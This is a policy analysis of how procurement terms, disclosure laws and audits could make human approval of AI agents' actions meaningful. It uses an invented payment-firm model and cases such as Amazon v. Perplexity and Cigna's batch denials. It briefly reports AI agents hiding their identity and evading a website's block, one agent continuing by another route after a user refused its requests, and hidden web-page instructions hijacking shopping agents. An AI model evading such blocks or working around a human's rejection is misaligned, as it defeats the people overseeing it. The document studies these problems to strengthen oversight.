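The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a method of scrambling data that NIST chose through an open international competition, spread much more widely. Anyone could use it for free. Leech, Ferris and Scott (2019) explain in *The Economic Impacts of the Advanced Encryption Standard, 1996–2017* that only federal agencies are legally required to use certified encryption methods, but industry bodies often build their own standards on the government's. NIST puts the economic impact of AES at $250 billion over 20 years. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier doubts that figure, arguing in *Calculating the Benefits of the Advanced Encryption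 Standard* (2019) that cryptographers would have produced another widely accepted method without AES. Leech and colleagues also describe new laws that called for encryption in finance and health care, so government purchasing was only one reason AES spread.

Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires US agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. Vendors use a standard form to describe how well their products comply, and many universities and state governments now ask for the same form. It is hard to tell how much more accessible these requirements have made products, because lawsuits and international web standards pushed vendors in the same direction.

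### How much AI vendors depend on government

The large AI developers don't appear to publish the public sector's share of their revenue, but Anthropic's Defense Department agreement, worth up to $200 million, allows a rough estimate. In February 2026 Anthropic said its revenue was running at $14 billion a year. Even if the department had spent the full $200 million in one year, that would have been about 1.4% of Anthropic's revenue at that rate. Sales to other agencies would raise the share, but probably not close to the 26% in construction.

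Some companies that build software around these models depend far more on government customers than model developers do. Palantir, for example, earned about 55% of its 2024 revenue from government. An approval term is therefore more likely to change such a company's core product than a model developer's.

Vendors already sell separate government versions of their products. OpenAI announced ChatGPT Gov in January 2025, and Anthropic announced its Claude Gov models for national security agencies that June. Anthropic said that Claude Gov refuses less often when working with classified material, so vendors can change how a model behaves for one group of customers as well as where it runs. They could add an approval requirement for government customers in the same way, without changing the commercial product.

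Contract terms can make this separation worse. The Coalition for Government Procurement, a vendor association, warned of "tailored, government-unique development" in *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001*, its response to the March 2026 draft of the GSA clause. In the association's reading, the draft would have given the government ownership of any feature a vendor built specially for it and barred the vendor from using that feature in its commercial products. The association has an interest in weaker terms, but its objection is good. If Ford had been barred from reusing its airbag design, the 1985 order could not have led to the 1986 option. An agency that wants an approval step to spread should let the vendor keep the right to sell it.

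### Is an approval step like an airbag?

An approval step is more like a seat belt than an airbag. An airbag requires no effort from the driver, and few drivers would pay to remove it. An approval step takes a person's time whenever it operates, and a customer can often switch it off. Seat belts had been standard in new American cars since the late 1960s, but Albaum reports that only 39% of people were wearing them in a 19-city survey in the first half of 1986. Use was 46% in states that required it.

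The feature and its use should therefore have separate forecasts. These are judgments based on the cases above, because no study appears to have measured a spillover from an AI purchasing rule.

| Feature or practice | Main cost to a private customer | Likely to spread? |
|---|---|---|
| Screen for approving actions | Little once the vendor has built it | Yes, as an option |
| Log of the agent's actions | Storage and privacy risk | Yes, if vendors agree on a format |
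| Limits on what the agent may do | Some lost convenience | Yes, and many customers would use them |
| Requiring approval of risky actions | Reviewers' wages and delay | Only where customers bear enough of the harm |
| Reading each action before approving it | The same wages and delay | Unlikely without a separate incentive |

Logging requirements are the closest match to the airbag order. The Coalition for Government Procurement says that some tools for recording an agent's intermediate steps don't exist yet in commercial products. A government order could pay to develop them. If agencies also agreed on one free, public format for logs and approval requests, as NIST did for encryption, banks and insurers could ask for the same format. Testers might then learn to check approvals in that format, much as architects learned LEED.

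An approval screen alone wouldn't change the invented payment firm's decision, because reviewing the riskiest 5% of payments would still cost $37,500 and save only $24,000. The firm would break even if a better screen cut each review from a minute to 38 seconds, lowering the cost per review from 75 cents to 48. If an agency's order led a vendor to build a screen that let clerks work at that speed and still catch 60% of harmful errors, private firms would have a reason to use it without any new liability. An agency could encourage this by testing competing products with its own clerks and scoring them on speed and errors caught.

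An agency could also buy only from vendors whose ordinary commercial product asks for approval by default. This rule would affect private customers more directly, but those customers could still change the setting, and vendors with few government sales might not bid.

### Measuring a spillover

The analyst needs a baseline from before vendors started preparing for the rule. For the GSA clause, that means before the first draft appeared on March 6, 2026, not before the final version took effect in October. Simcoe and Toffel found that building professionals in neighboring cities were training faster before the policies began, possibly because of the public debate. Old product manuals and archived settings pages can show which approval features a vendor offered at the time, whether they were on by default, and whether they cost extra.

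The analyst should then follow private customers for at least two years and record how many require approval, for which actions, and how often reviewers reject one. Counting only the products that offer an approval button would suggest a spillover even if no customer used the button. Vendors hold most of the data on use, so an agency should ask for totals as a condition of the contract.

The estimate also needs a comparison group, because approval requirements may become more or less common for other reasons. Suppose that, among private customers of vendors that sell to the government, the share requiring approval of risky payments rises from 20% to 35%. Among customers of similar vendors with no government sales, it rises from 20% to 30%. The estimated spillover is then 5 of the 15 percentage points. If the first group has 1,000 customers like the invented payment firm, 50 more firms review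 their riskiest payments because of the spillover. Their reviews cost $1.9 million a year in total and, if genuine, prevent $12 million of harm.

This estimate would be too low if vendors without government sales copied the feature from their competitors. Even with 1,000 customers, it would be very uncertain if they all bought from two vendors, because one product manager's decision could produce the whole result. Comparing features within the same product can help show whether the purchasing rule caused the change. If the government requires logs but not spending limits, and both become more common at the same rate, the rule probably isn't the cause.

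The analyst should record other changes that happen at the same time, such as the EU's new product liability rules. The analyst should also keep vendors that stop selling to the government in their original group. Otherwise a company like the one that gave up federal sales over the cost of certification would move into the comparison group, and the analyst would miss one of the rule's effects.

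## Requiring disclosure of autonomy and of AI agents in transactions

A purchasing term reaches private customers only if vendors choose to extend it to them, but a legislature can require disclosure from every firm.

The effect depends on who acts on the information, and each of three possible duties informs different people:

| Duty | Who can act on the information | How autonomy could become more expensive |
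|---|---|---|
| Tell the other party that it is dealing with an AI agent | The customer, supplier or website on the other side | They refuse to deal, demand better terms, or learn whom to sue |
| Publish how far a product acts alone | Buyers and insurers | Sales fall, premiums rise, and a false statement helps a victim in court |
| Report incidents to a regulator | The regulator, and victims if the reports are public | The regulator investigates, and victims can show that the firm knew of the danger |

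The content of the notice determines whether it favors bounded designs. In the invented payment example, a firm that pays for 10% of the harm loses $13,500 a year by reviewing its riskiest payments. Suppose having to publish that nobody checks those payments made 28 of its 1,000 clients leave. If each client brings in $500 of profit, the firm would lose $14,000, so review would become worthwhile.

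A notice stating only that an AI agent made the payment would not have this effect. The firm would have to give it with or without review, so it would lose the same clients either way, and M in the break-even condition would stay at zero. Such a notice discourages firms from using AI at all, rather than from using it without approval.

### What the law requires so far

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. According to FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

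The EU delayed only a small part of Article 50. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that developers must also mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format. The EU gave developers until 2 December 2026 to comply for systems that were on the market before 2 August.

Article 50 protects people, so it does not appear to apply when an AI agent places an order with a shop's software and no person is on the other side. Developers don't have to reveal whether anyone approves an agent's actions. The article rewards human review in one case, by letting a firm publish AI-generated text on a matter of public interest without a label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

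California's bot disclosure law, in force since July 2019, is narrower. It bars anyone from using a bot to mislead a person in California about its artificial identity to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot avoids liability. The law defines a bot as an online account where all or substantially all of the actions or posts are not the result of a person, so a firm whose clerk clicks "approve" on every message could argue it isn't using a bot.

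Utah requires businesses to tell customers when they are using generative AI to interact with them, if the customers clearly ask. A 2025 Maine law requires a notice when a chatbot could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human. Legislators wrote these laws for chatbots that talk to consumers, not for agents that buy things on a consumer's behalf.

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, a 2026 bill, addresses agents that make purchases. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, the bill would require consumer agents to have documented authorization that is limited in scope and revocable by the user, and to keep records of their actions. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would identify standards for how agents prove their identity to online platforms. The limit on scope would favor bounded designs more directly than a notice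 would.

A 2025 California law requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, generally within 15 days. These incidents include deaths or injuries that result from losing control of a model, but a misdirected payment wouldn't qualify. The law exempts the reports from public records requests. The exemption probably weakens the reports' effect on liability, since Galasso and Luo found that reports in the FDA's hidden database of device problems did not make lawsuits more likely.

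The EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, but the EU has postponed the Act's high-risk rules. According to Lewis Silkin, these rules will apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by other EU safety rules.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

No general law clearly requires a shopping agent to identify itself to a website. Amazon has tried to enforce such a duty in court against Perplexity, whose Comet web browser has an AI assistant that can shop for the user.

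Browsers send a "user-agent string", a short text that names the software, with each request to a website. Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon recognize and block Comet, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). The AI Agent Index entry on Comet cites outside reports that it used the same string as the Chrome browser. In August 2025 Amazon set up a technical barrier against Comet. Amazon alleges that Perplexity released an update within 24 hours to evade the barrier, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Amazon sued in November.

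Amazon argues that shopping agents should operate openly and let stores decide whether to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. In its cease-and-desist letter to Perplexity, Amazon added that hiding the agent interfered with its efforts to manage security risks (Amazon, 2025).

Perplexity replies that such programs are "agents of the user", according to Engadget's *Amazon and Perplexity are fighting over the future of AI shopping*. On this view, a store has no more right to turn away a customer's software assistant than a human one. Perplexity also accuses Amazon of protecting its advertising and upselling from a competitor. Both companies have a commercial interest in the dispute, since Amazon has its own shopping agent.

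On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agents off Amazon's systems, finding "strong evidence" that it had broken federal and California anti-hacking laws (Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026)). The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit put the order on hold and then canceled it on August 4. Perplexity's browser, Comet, sends screenshots to the company's servers and gets back instructions for navigating the site, but only the user's browser contacts Amazon. The court therefore held that the user, rather than Perplexity, accessed Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool. It left that ruling in place on September 10 (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)).

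The court did not decide whether agents must identify themselves. It said it was not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). It left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort and said Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users.

Amazon now relies more on contract law. On September 21 it filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The accusation could be important because the August ruling depended on what Perplexity's servers did. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon had also just started blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, partly because Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing.

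Perplexity had a good reason not to identify Comet, since a website that can recognize an agent can refuse it. Amazon's objection applies to any outside agent it hasn't authorized, including one that asks the user to approve every purchase. A duty to identify agents could therefore hurt bounded agents as much as autonomous ones, and help the platform's own agent most.

A legislature could avoid this by requiring agents to identify themselves and barring large platforms from refusing agents that get the user's approval before each purchase. Amazon would probably object, since it argued in its request for a rehearing that website owners are "best positioned" to guard against harmful agents (MLex (2026)). That is a reasonable argument for letting a platform block agents that behave dangerously, but not for letting it block every competitor.

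### What developers disclose voluntarily

Few developers volunteer this information. Staufer and colleagues recorded what the developers of 30 prominent agents had made public by December 31, 2025.

| Finding | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI | 21 |
| Publish a stable user-agent string and network addresses | 7 |
| Use browser-like strings and local or home network addresses, so they resemble human visitors | 6 |
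| Sign each web request so that the website can verify its source | 1 |
| No published results from internal safety tests | 25 |
| No information about testing by outsiders | 23 |

These counts come from public documents and correspondence with developers, not from tests of the agents. Some of the 21 may identify themselves even though their developers have not documented it. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* also reports that developers had disclosed safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of the 13 most autonomous systems.

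It can be hard to learn from public documents how far a product acts on its own. According to the paper describing the index, users cannot easily intervene in a Comet task until it finishes, but according to the online entry for Comet, they can pause or stop it at any time. If specialists can't give a consistent answer, an ordinary buyer is unlikely to find the right one. This is an argument for requiring developers to answer specific questions.

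### How agent identifiers and activity logs would work

Alan Chan and colleagues proposed identifiers and activity logs for agents in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), and developed the first idea in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024). Combined with the signing method that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT Agent, the one agent in the index that signs its requests, their proposals might work like this for a payment agent:

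1. The deployer gives each running copy of the agent an ID, linked to a record that names the underlying model and the firm responsible.
2. The agent's software attaches the ID to each payment request and signs the request with a secret key.
3. The bank checks the signature against a public key that the deployer has published. If they match, the request came from someone who holds the secret key, and nobody has altered the signed parts on the way.
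4. The bank reads the record and decides whether to pay, refuse, or ask for a person's approval.
5. The deployer logs the request, the limits in force and any approval. If the money goes missing, the ID leads investigators to the right entries.

The signature identifies the sender but doesn't show whether a person approved the payment. A clerk could sign approvals with a second key that the agent can't use. The bank would then know that someone had approved the payment, but not whether they had read the details first.

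Anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave out the agent's ID. Chan and colleagues suggest that the services an agent relies on could require one. A bank can enforce this by refusing any automated payment without a valid signature. Enforcement is harder for a shop that is open to the public, because an agent without an ID may look like an ordinary customer using Chrome.

### How people react when they know

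Customers may be much less likely to buy when they know they are dealing with AI. Xueming Luo and colleagues tested this in *Machines vs. Humans* (2019) with more than 6,200 customers of a financial company, who received sales calls about renewing a loan. Chatbots that didn't identify themselves sold as well as proficient human staff. When the chatbot identified itself at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80%.

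People also cooperate less with a machine when they know it is one. Fatimah Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019) had people play a repeated game in which both players do better if they cooperate but each is tempted to cheat. Bots posing as humans were better than real humans at getting their partners to cooperate, but bots lost this advantage when their partners knew they were bots.

Both experiments predate ChatGPT, so the reaction may be weaker now that people are used to AI. If anything like the 80% drop remains, firms have a strong reason to hide their agents, and a disclosure law without enforcement would mostly hurt honest firms. The reaction also seems to have little to do with risk. Customers in the loan experiment perceived the identified chatbot as less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it sold just as well when they didn't know it was a chatbot. Neither experiment shows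 that people would respond differently to an agent with human approval than to one without it.

### When disclosure changes what sellers do

Restaurant hygiene grades are a well-known case of disclosure that seemed to make sellers safer. In 1998 Los Angeles County began giving restaurants letter grades to display, based on inspection scores. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie, 2003) found that scores rose, customers became more sensitive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 20%.

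The health result has not held up. Daniel Ho and colleagues re-examined it with better data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state before the grades began, so illness was bound to fall afterward. Using the same method, they found a similar improvement in nearby counties that had not changed their grading. The higher scores may partly reflect more lenient inspectors, since a point or two could now decide whether a restaurant got an A.

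Disclosure can also lead sellers to improve the published number in harmful ways. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart bypass surgery. David Dranove and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, found that doctors and hospitals responded by operating on healthier patients, and that sicker patients did worse.

An AI firm could do much the same with its approval rate. In the invented payment example, suppose clerks approve the 950,000 low-risk payments and let the riskiest 50,000 go out without review. The firm could truthfully advertise that people approve 95% of its payments, even though the other 5% account for 80% of the expected harm. A firm that reviewed only those 50,000 would prevent far more harm but would have to report a rate of 5%.

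### Notices nobody reads and labels that mislead

Most people ignore long notices. For *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Yannis Bakos and colleagues tracked visitors to software companies' websites and found that only one or two shoppers in 1,000 opened the license agreement. A statement about autonomy buried in an AI product's terms would probably be read no more often. Disclosure can still work if the few people who read it carefully have enough influence, as an insurer does when setting a premium or a large client does when choosing a payment service.

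Some readers of these disclosures may be AI agents. Christoph Busch argues, in an article summarized by The Regulatory Review, that EU consumer law assumes a person evaluates the information before buying. A buyer's agent could read every notice and reject any seller that doesn't review risky payments, which few people would have the patience to do. Firms would have to publish the information in a standard machine-readable form for this to work. But hidden instructions on a web page could cause the agent to make a purchase its user didn't want, and the agent's developer could configure it to favor shops that share revenue with the developer. Disclosure would therefore also need to cover whose interests the agent serves.

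Readers can learn little from a label such as "human supervised", which could apply whether a clerk reads every payment or a manager looks at a dashboard once a week. HubSpot's Breeze agents, for example, require approval by default, but Staufer and colleagues note that agents triggered automatically can run in the background without it. A vendor could truthfully call such a product human supervised.

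A disclosure rule should therefore ask for figures on specified actions instead of a general description. For transfers above $10,000, a payment firm might have to publish the share that a person approved beforehand, the median approval time, and the share that reviewers rejected. The law should set the threshold so that firms can't choose one that makes them look good. If the firm's clerks clicked "approve" after three seconds, clients could see that in the median. The firm could still raise the median by making clerks leave each payment on the screen for a minute without reading it.

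## Testing whether human approval is real

A rule that rewards human approval gives firms a reason to have people click "approve" without reading, and the reward is larger if every payment is approved this way.

In the invented payment example, suppose a clerk spends three seconds on each of the million payments and catches 5% of the harmful errors. The review takes 833 hours a year and costs $37,500. Suppose also that the firm is strictly liable for all the harm its agent causes, but goes back to paying for only 10% of it if a person has approved every payment.

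| What the firm does (all figures invented) | Yearly total if approval cuts its share to 10% | Yearly total if it pays for all harm regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews nothing | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Genuinely reviews the riskiest 5% | $297,500 | $297,500 |
| Clicks "approve" on everything | $85,000 | $512,500 |
| Genuinely reviews everything | $770,000 | $950,000 |

Under the rule that rewards approval, clicking approve is by far the firm's cheapest choice, but it prevents only $25,000 of harm a year. Reviewing the riskiest 5% would prevent $240,000. If the firm pays for all the harm whether or not anyone clicked, clicking approve leaves it $12,500 worse off than full autonomy, so the firm no longer has a financial reason to do it.

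Some rules, however, depend on human approval, such as purchasing terms that require it and safe harbors that reward oversight. So do some arguments about whom a victim can sue. Whoever enforces such a rule needs a way to tell whether people read what they approved or just clicked.

### How well people catch mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a related problem, approval fatigue, in which people who face many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve.

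*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2021) reviews 41 policies and finds three approaches. Some policies restrict decisions made solely by an algorithm, but an agency can get around this by having an official rubber-stamp the output. Others stress that officials may override the algorithm, but people are poor at telling which outputs are wrong and often override good ones. The rest require meaningful human input, usually with explanations or training, but Green found little evidence that either makes people good overseers. Green concludes that such policies create a false sense of security and help agencies and vendors avoid responsibility.

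Experiments give some idea of how often people miss an automated system's errors. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka and colleagues had students monitor a simulated flight. When an automated aid failed to flag a problem, students who had the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. Experts make such mistakes too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed radiologists an AI system's rating of each scan. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of scans correctly when the AI system was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

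Rare errors are also easier to miss. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, 2005) found that volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. Harmful payments are rarer still in the invented example, at one in 20,000.

Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. This figure proves little by itself, since a perfect reviewer in the payment example would approve 99.995% of payments. Better evidence comes from the experiment in which testers blocked only 13.6% of dangerous commands. They blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so some of the decline may come from differences between testers with long and short sessions. But a clerk who spends a minute on each payment reviews 50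 within the first hour, so a similar decline could begin that soon.

People can do better in other conditions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested whether people would stop an agent from overreaching. In the human-in-the-loop group, participants approved 96 of 238 overreaching actions (40%) and stopped the other 60%. Each person faced seven such actions, which is far more often than a payment clerk would see an error. Because results range from 5% to 60%, a firm has to measure its own catch rate instead of relying on another study's.

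Users miss some harmful actions because the approval prompt doesn't show what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that failures in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it also approves whatever code the script contains.

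### Claim denials at Cigna

Many US states require an insurance company's doctor to review a claim before the company rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023, citing internal documents, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied over 300,000 requests for payment in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. An algorithm flagged tests and treatments that didn't match Cigna's list for the patient's diagnosis, and doctors signed the denials in batches. A former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 denials took ten seconds.

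Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody was denied care. It also said it was "incorrect" that its doctors rejected cases without examining them, but declined to give details. Alan Muney, who developed the system, told ProPublica that his team had earlier built a similar one at UnitedHealthcare. UnitedHealthcare didn't directly address whether it uses such a system, but said its coverage decisions comply with the law.

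Cigna members later sued in federal court in California, alleging that the company had failed to give claims the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state rules require. Cigna called the lawsuit "highly questionable", according to The Hospitalist.

An average of 1.2 seconds suggests that the doctors weren't judging individual patients, though the list may have been right about most of the denials. Cigna also had little reason to make the doctors slow down. It estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal, so, like the invented payment firm, it could expect to pay for few of its mistakes.

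### What the law requires

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the EU AI Act's human oversight rule, which requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system. A separate article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

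Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, and it sets no minimum catch rate. It is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. A deployer can't act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law allows exceptions for policing and border control.

These duties are among the postponed high-risk rules, so they start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) generally exempts systems already on the market by the relevant date until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The invented payment agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

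*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticizes the Act for making developers responsible for alerting overseers to automation bias, when the system's design and the context of its use also cause the bias. The paper also finds this duty hard to enforce. A regulator can check whether a clerk saw a warning, but a clerk who has read it may still approve 400 payments in a morning without checking them.

The EU Court of Justice has gone further in looking past a formal human decision. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing that significantly affect a person. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only supplied scores and that its clients made the decisions. In *Case C‑634/21* (2023), the court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency could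 avoid Article 22 by leaving the final decision to the lender, which usually couldn't explain the score to the applicant.

Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling relied on the German court's factual finding that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. By the same reasoning, a bank employee's signature would count for little if the employee nearly always followed the score. Records of how often people depart from a system's output could therefore become important evidence. The ruling protects individuals, so it wouldn't help a company whose payment went astray. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22, so anyone relying on the ruling should check the current text.

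California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, is more specific about what the reviewer must do. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may decide that care isn't medically necessary, and that person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's circumstances. A doctor who signs a denial without opening the file breaks this rule even if the algorithm's recommendation was right. The act sets no minimum review time or maximum caseload, so a regulator would still need evidence of what the doctor did.

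### A test procedure

No single measure can show that human approval is real, because a firm can manipulate any one measure. An auditor should collect several and check whether they contradict each other.

| Measure | How a firm could game it | How an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | Leave each payment on the screen unread | Compare the claimed review time with the hours staff worked |
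| Override rate | Reject harmless payments, then approve them when the agent resubmits | Follow a sample of rejections to the end |
| Planted errors caught | Use obvious errors or warn the reviewers | Have an outsider design and schedule them |
| Reviewer's information | Supply a huge file, or only the agent's own summary | Plant errors that show up only in the original bill |
| Reviewer's authority | Let the agent or a manager go around a rejection | Check whether rejected payments went out anyway |
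| Workload | Put 500 payments into one approval | Count payments instead of clicks |
| Penalties for rejecting | Keep the pressure informal | Interview reviewers in confidence and compare their pay |

Checking reviewers' hours is simple and can expose a false record. One Cigna doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months. Spending a minute on each would have taken about 2,000 hours, or six times what a full-time employee works in that period.

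The override rate is easy to misread because a low rate can be a sign of good work. In the invented example, genuine review stops only 24 of the 50,000 riskiest payments, or about 0.05%. If a regulator demanded a minimum rejection rate, reviewers would meet it mostly by rejecting good payments.

A reviewer judging a payment needs to see the bill, any recent change to the supplier's bank details, and related payments. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) addresses cases where each action looks acceptable but the actions together do something the user never wanted. It recommends that the approval screen restate what the user asked for and show the actions' combined effect.

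Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in a 2021 experiment that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. Making people think before they see the AI's output may work better. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* gives the example of a judge who has to enter reasons before seeing a risk score. Similarly, a clerk could type in the amount and account number from the bill before seeing the agent's version. If this doubled the review time, checking the riskiest 5% would cost another $37,500 a year, so the catch rate would have to rise by more than 9.4 percentage points to justify the cost.

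A reviewer also needs to know that the agent won't work around a rejection. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several of an agent's requests, but the agent continued using another approach.

Employers can punish careful reviewers without forbidding rejections. Cigna sent its medical directors monthly scorecards showing how fast they had cleared cases. A later ProPublica story reported a four-minute target for deciding whether to approve expensive care in advance. Doctors complained that they couldn't do a good job in that time. A 2023 investigation by the news site STAT reported that managers at a UnitedHealth subsidiary told staff to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length an algorithm predicted. UnitedHealth said the algorithm was only a guide. Requiring staff to explain every recommendation they reject, but none they approve,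 is enough to encourage approval.

A firm should base its workload cap on its own tests. If clerks catch 60% of planted errors in their first hour and 30% in their third, it should rotate them after an hour or two. Anthropic's figure of 50 prompts is a reason to look for such a decline, but the right cap for payments may be quite different.

### A planted-error calculation

Planted errors measure the catch rate directly: the auditor counts how many the clerks stop, and the software holds back any that they approve.

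The number of planted errors needed for a given precision, with 95% confidence, is roughly:

n = 3.84 × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here p is the expected catch rate and d is the margin of error. If the invented firm claims a catch rate of 60% and the auditor wants to be within 10 percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.01, or about 92. The auditor rounds this up to 100 and spreads the errors among the riskiest 5% of payments, on different days and at different times.

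Suppose the clerks catch 52 of the 100 planted errors. The estimated catch rate is 52%, with a range of about 42–62%. The auditor can't reject the firm's claim of 60%, but can rule out that approval is merely nominal. On these figures, review prevents between $169,000 and $247,000 of harm a year, well above its $37,500 cost. Halving the margin of error would take about 400 planted errors.

A smaller test is enough to detect clerks who click "approve" without checking. Suppose the auditor plants 20 errors and requires the clerks to catch at least five. Clerks who catch 5% of errors have about a 1 in 400 chance of passing, while clerks who catch 60% have about a 1 in 3,000 chance of failing.

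Reviewing 100 planted payments costs $75 in clerks' time, plus the cost of designing the payments. This test is far cheaper than the 60,000-payment audit needed to check the agent's own error rate.

The estimate is useful only if the planted errors resemble the real threats. If the real danger is a fraudster who copies a supplier's invoice perfectly, catching misspelled names proves little. The auditor should base the errors on past losses and include some that the firm hasn't seen before. The auditor must also count how many good payments the clerks stop, because a clerk who rejects everything would catch all 100 planted errors.

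Planting errors also changes the catch rate it is meant to measure. The 100 extra errors raise the share of bad payments from 1 in 1,250 to about 1 in 360, and Wolfe and colleagues' results suggest that people miss a smaller share of errors when errors are more common. The measured catch rate may therefore be too high for periods without tests. A firm that keeps testing all year may make the people approving payments more vigilant.

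### Reviewing few actions well

In the invented example, reviewing every payment for three seconds takes 833 hours and costs $37,500. Spending one minute on each of the riskiest 5% takes the same time and money but prevents nearly ten times as much harm. A rule that requires approval of every action pushes firms toward three-second reviews unless it also funds and enforces far more review time.

Some evidence suggests that people take larger, less frequent decisions more seriously. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 39% of the plans it submits for approval, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. Users may have more to disagree with in a plan, so the gap doesn't prove that they read plans more carefully.

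*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a design that sends people fewer decisions. Software blocks forbidden actions, allows low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person, based on how much damage an action could do and whether anyone can undo it. For payments, the software might block transfers to sanctioned accounts, pay routine bills from known suppliers, and hold any payment to a newly changed bank account for a person to review.

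The software could let a harmful payment through without sending it to a clerk. But the sorting doesn't have to be excellent. Even if the 5% of payments sent to clerks contained only 10% of the expected harm, genuine review would prevent $30,000 of harm, which is more than clerks would prevent by clicking through every payment.

An auditor can test the sorting software and the clerks together by planting errors before the sorting step. If the software sends 80% of the planted errors to a clerk and the clerk catches 60% of those, the whole process catches 48%. A firm that reported only the clerk's 60% would omit the 20% of errors that no clerk saw.

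The auditor should also find out how often the reviewer catches errors that the software misses. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the human testers caught only six of those. A reviewer working after such a check would have added very little, even though every command would have been recorded as approved by a human. An auditor could detect this by planting errors that the software is known to miss, and the firm would learn which mistakes its reviewers need to practice finding.

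## Deciding who pays when a person approved the action

A record of human approval can affect who pays for a mistake, as well as whether anyone catches it. The record names a person who saw the action and let it go ahead. The public can blame that person and the victim can sue them, even if the approver had little chance of noticing the error.

### Blame and legal cost

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The person takes the blame for an automated system they had little power to control, which protects the technology's reputation. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators turned off backup pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. Newspapers blamed human error, even though the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank and managers had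 kept the plant running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

Elish doesn't expect operators to be blamed after every accident. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. The operators couldn't see that anything had gone wrong, and investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer before the story became public. Someone who clicked "approve" is easier to blame than a Therac-25 operator, because the log shows that they saw the action before it was carried out.

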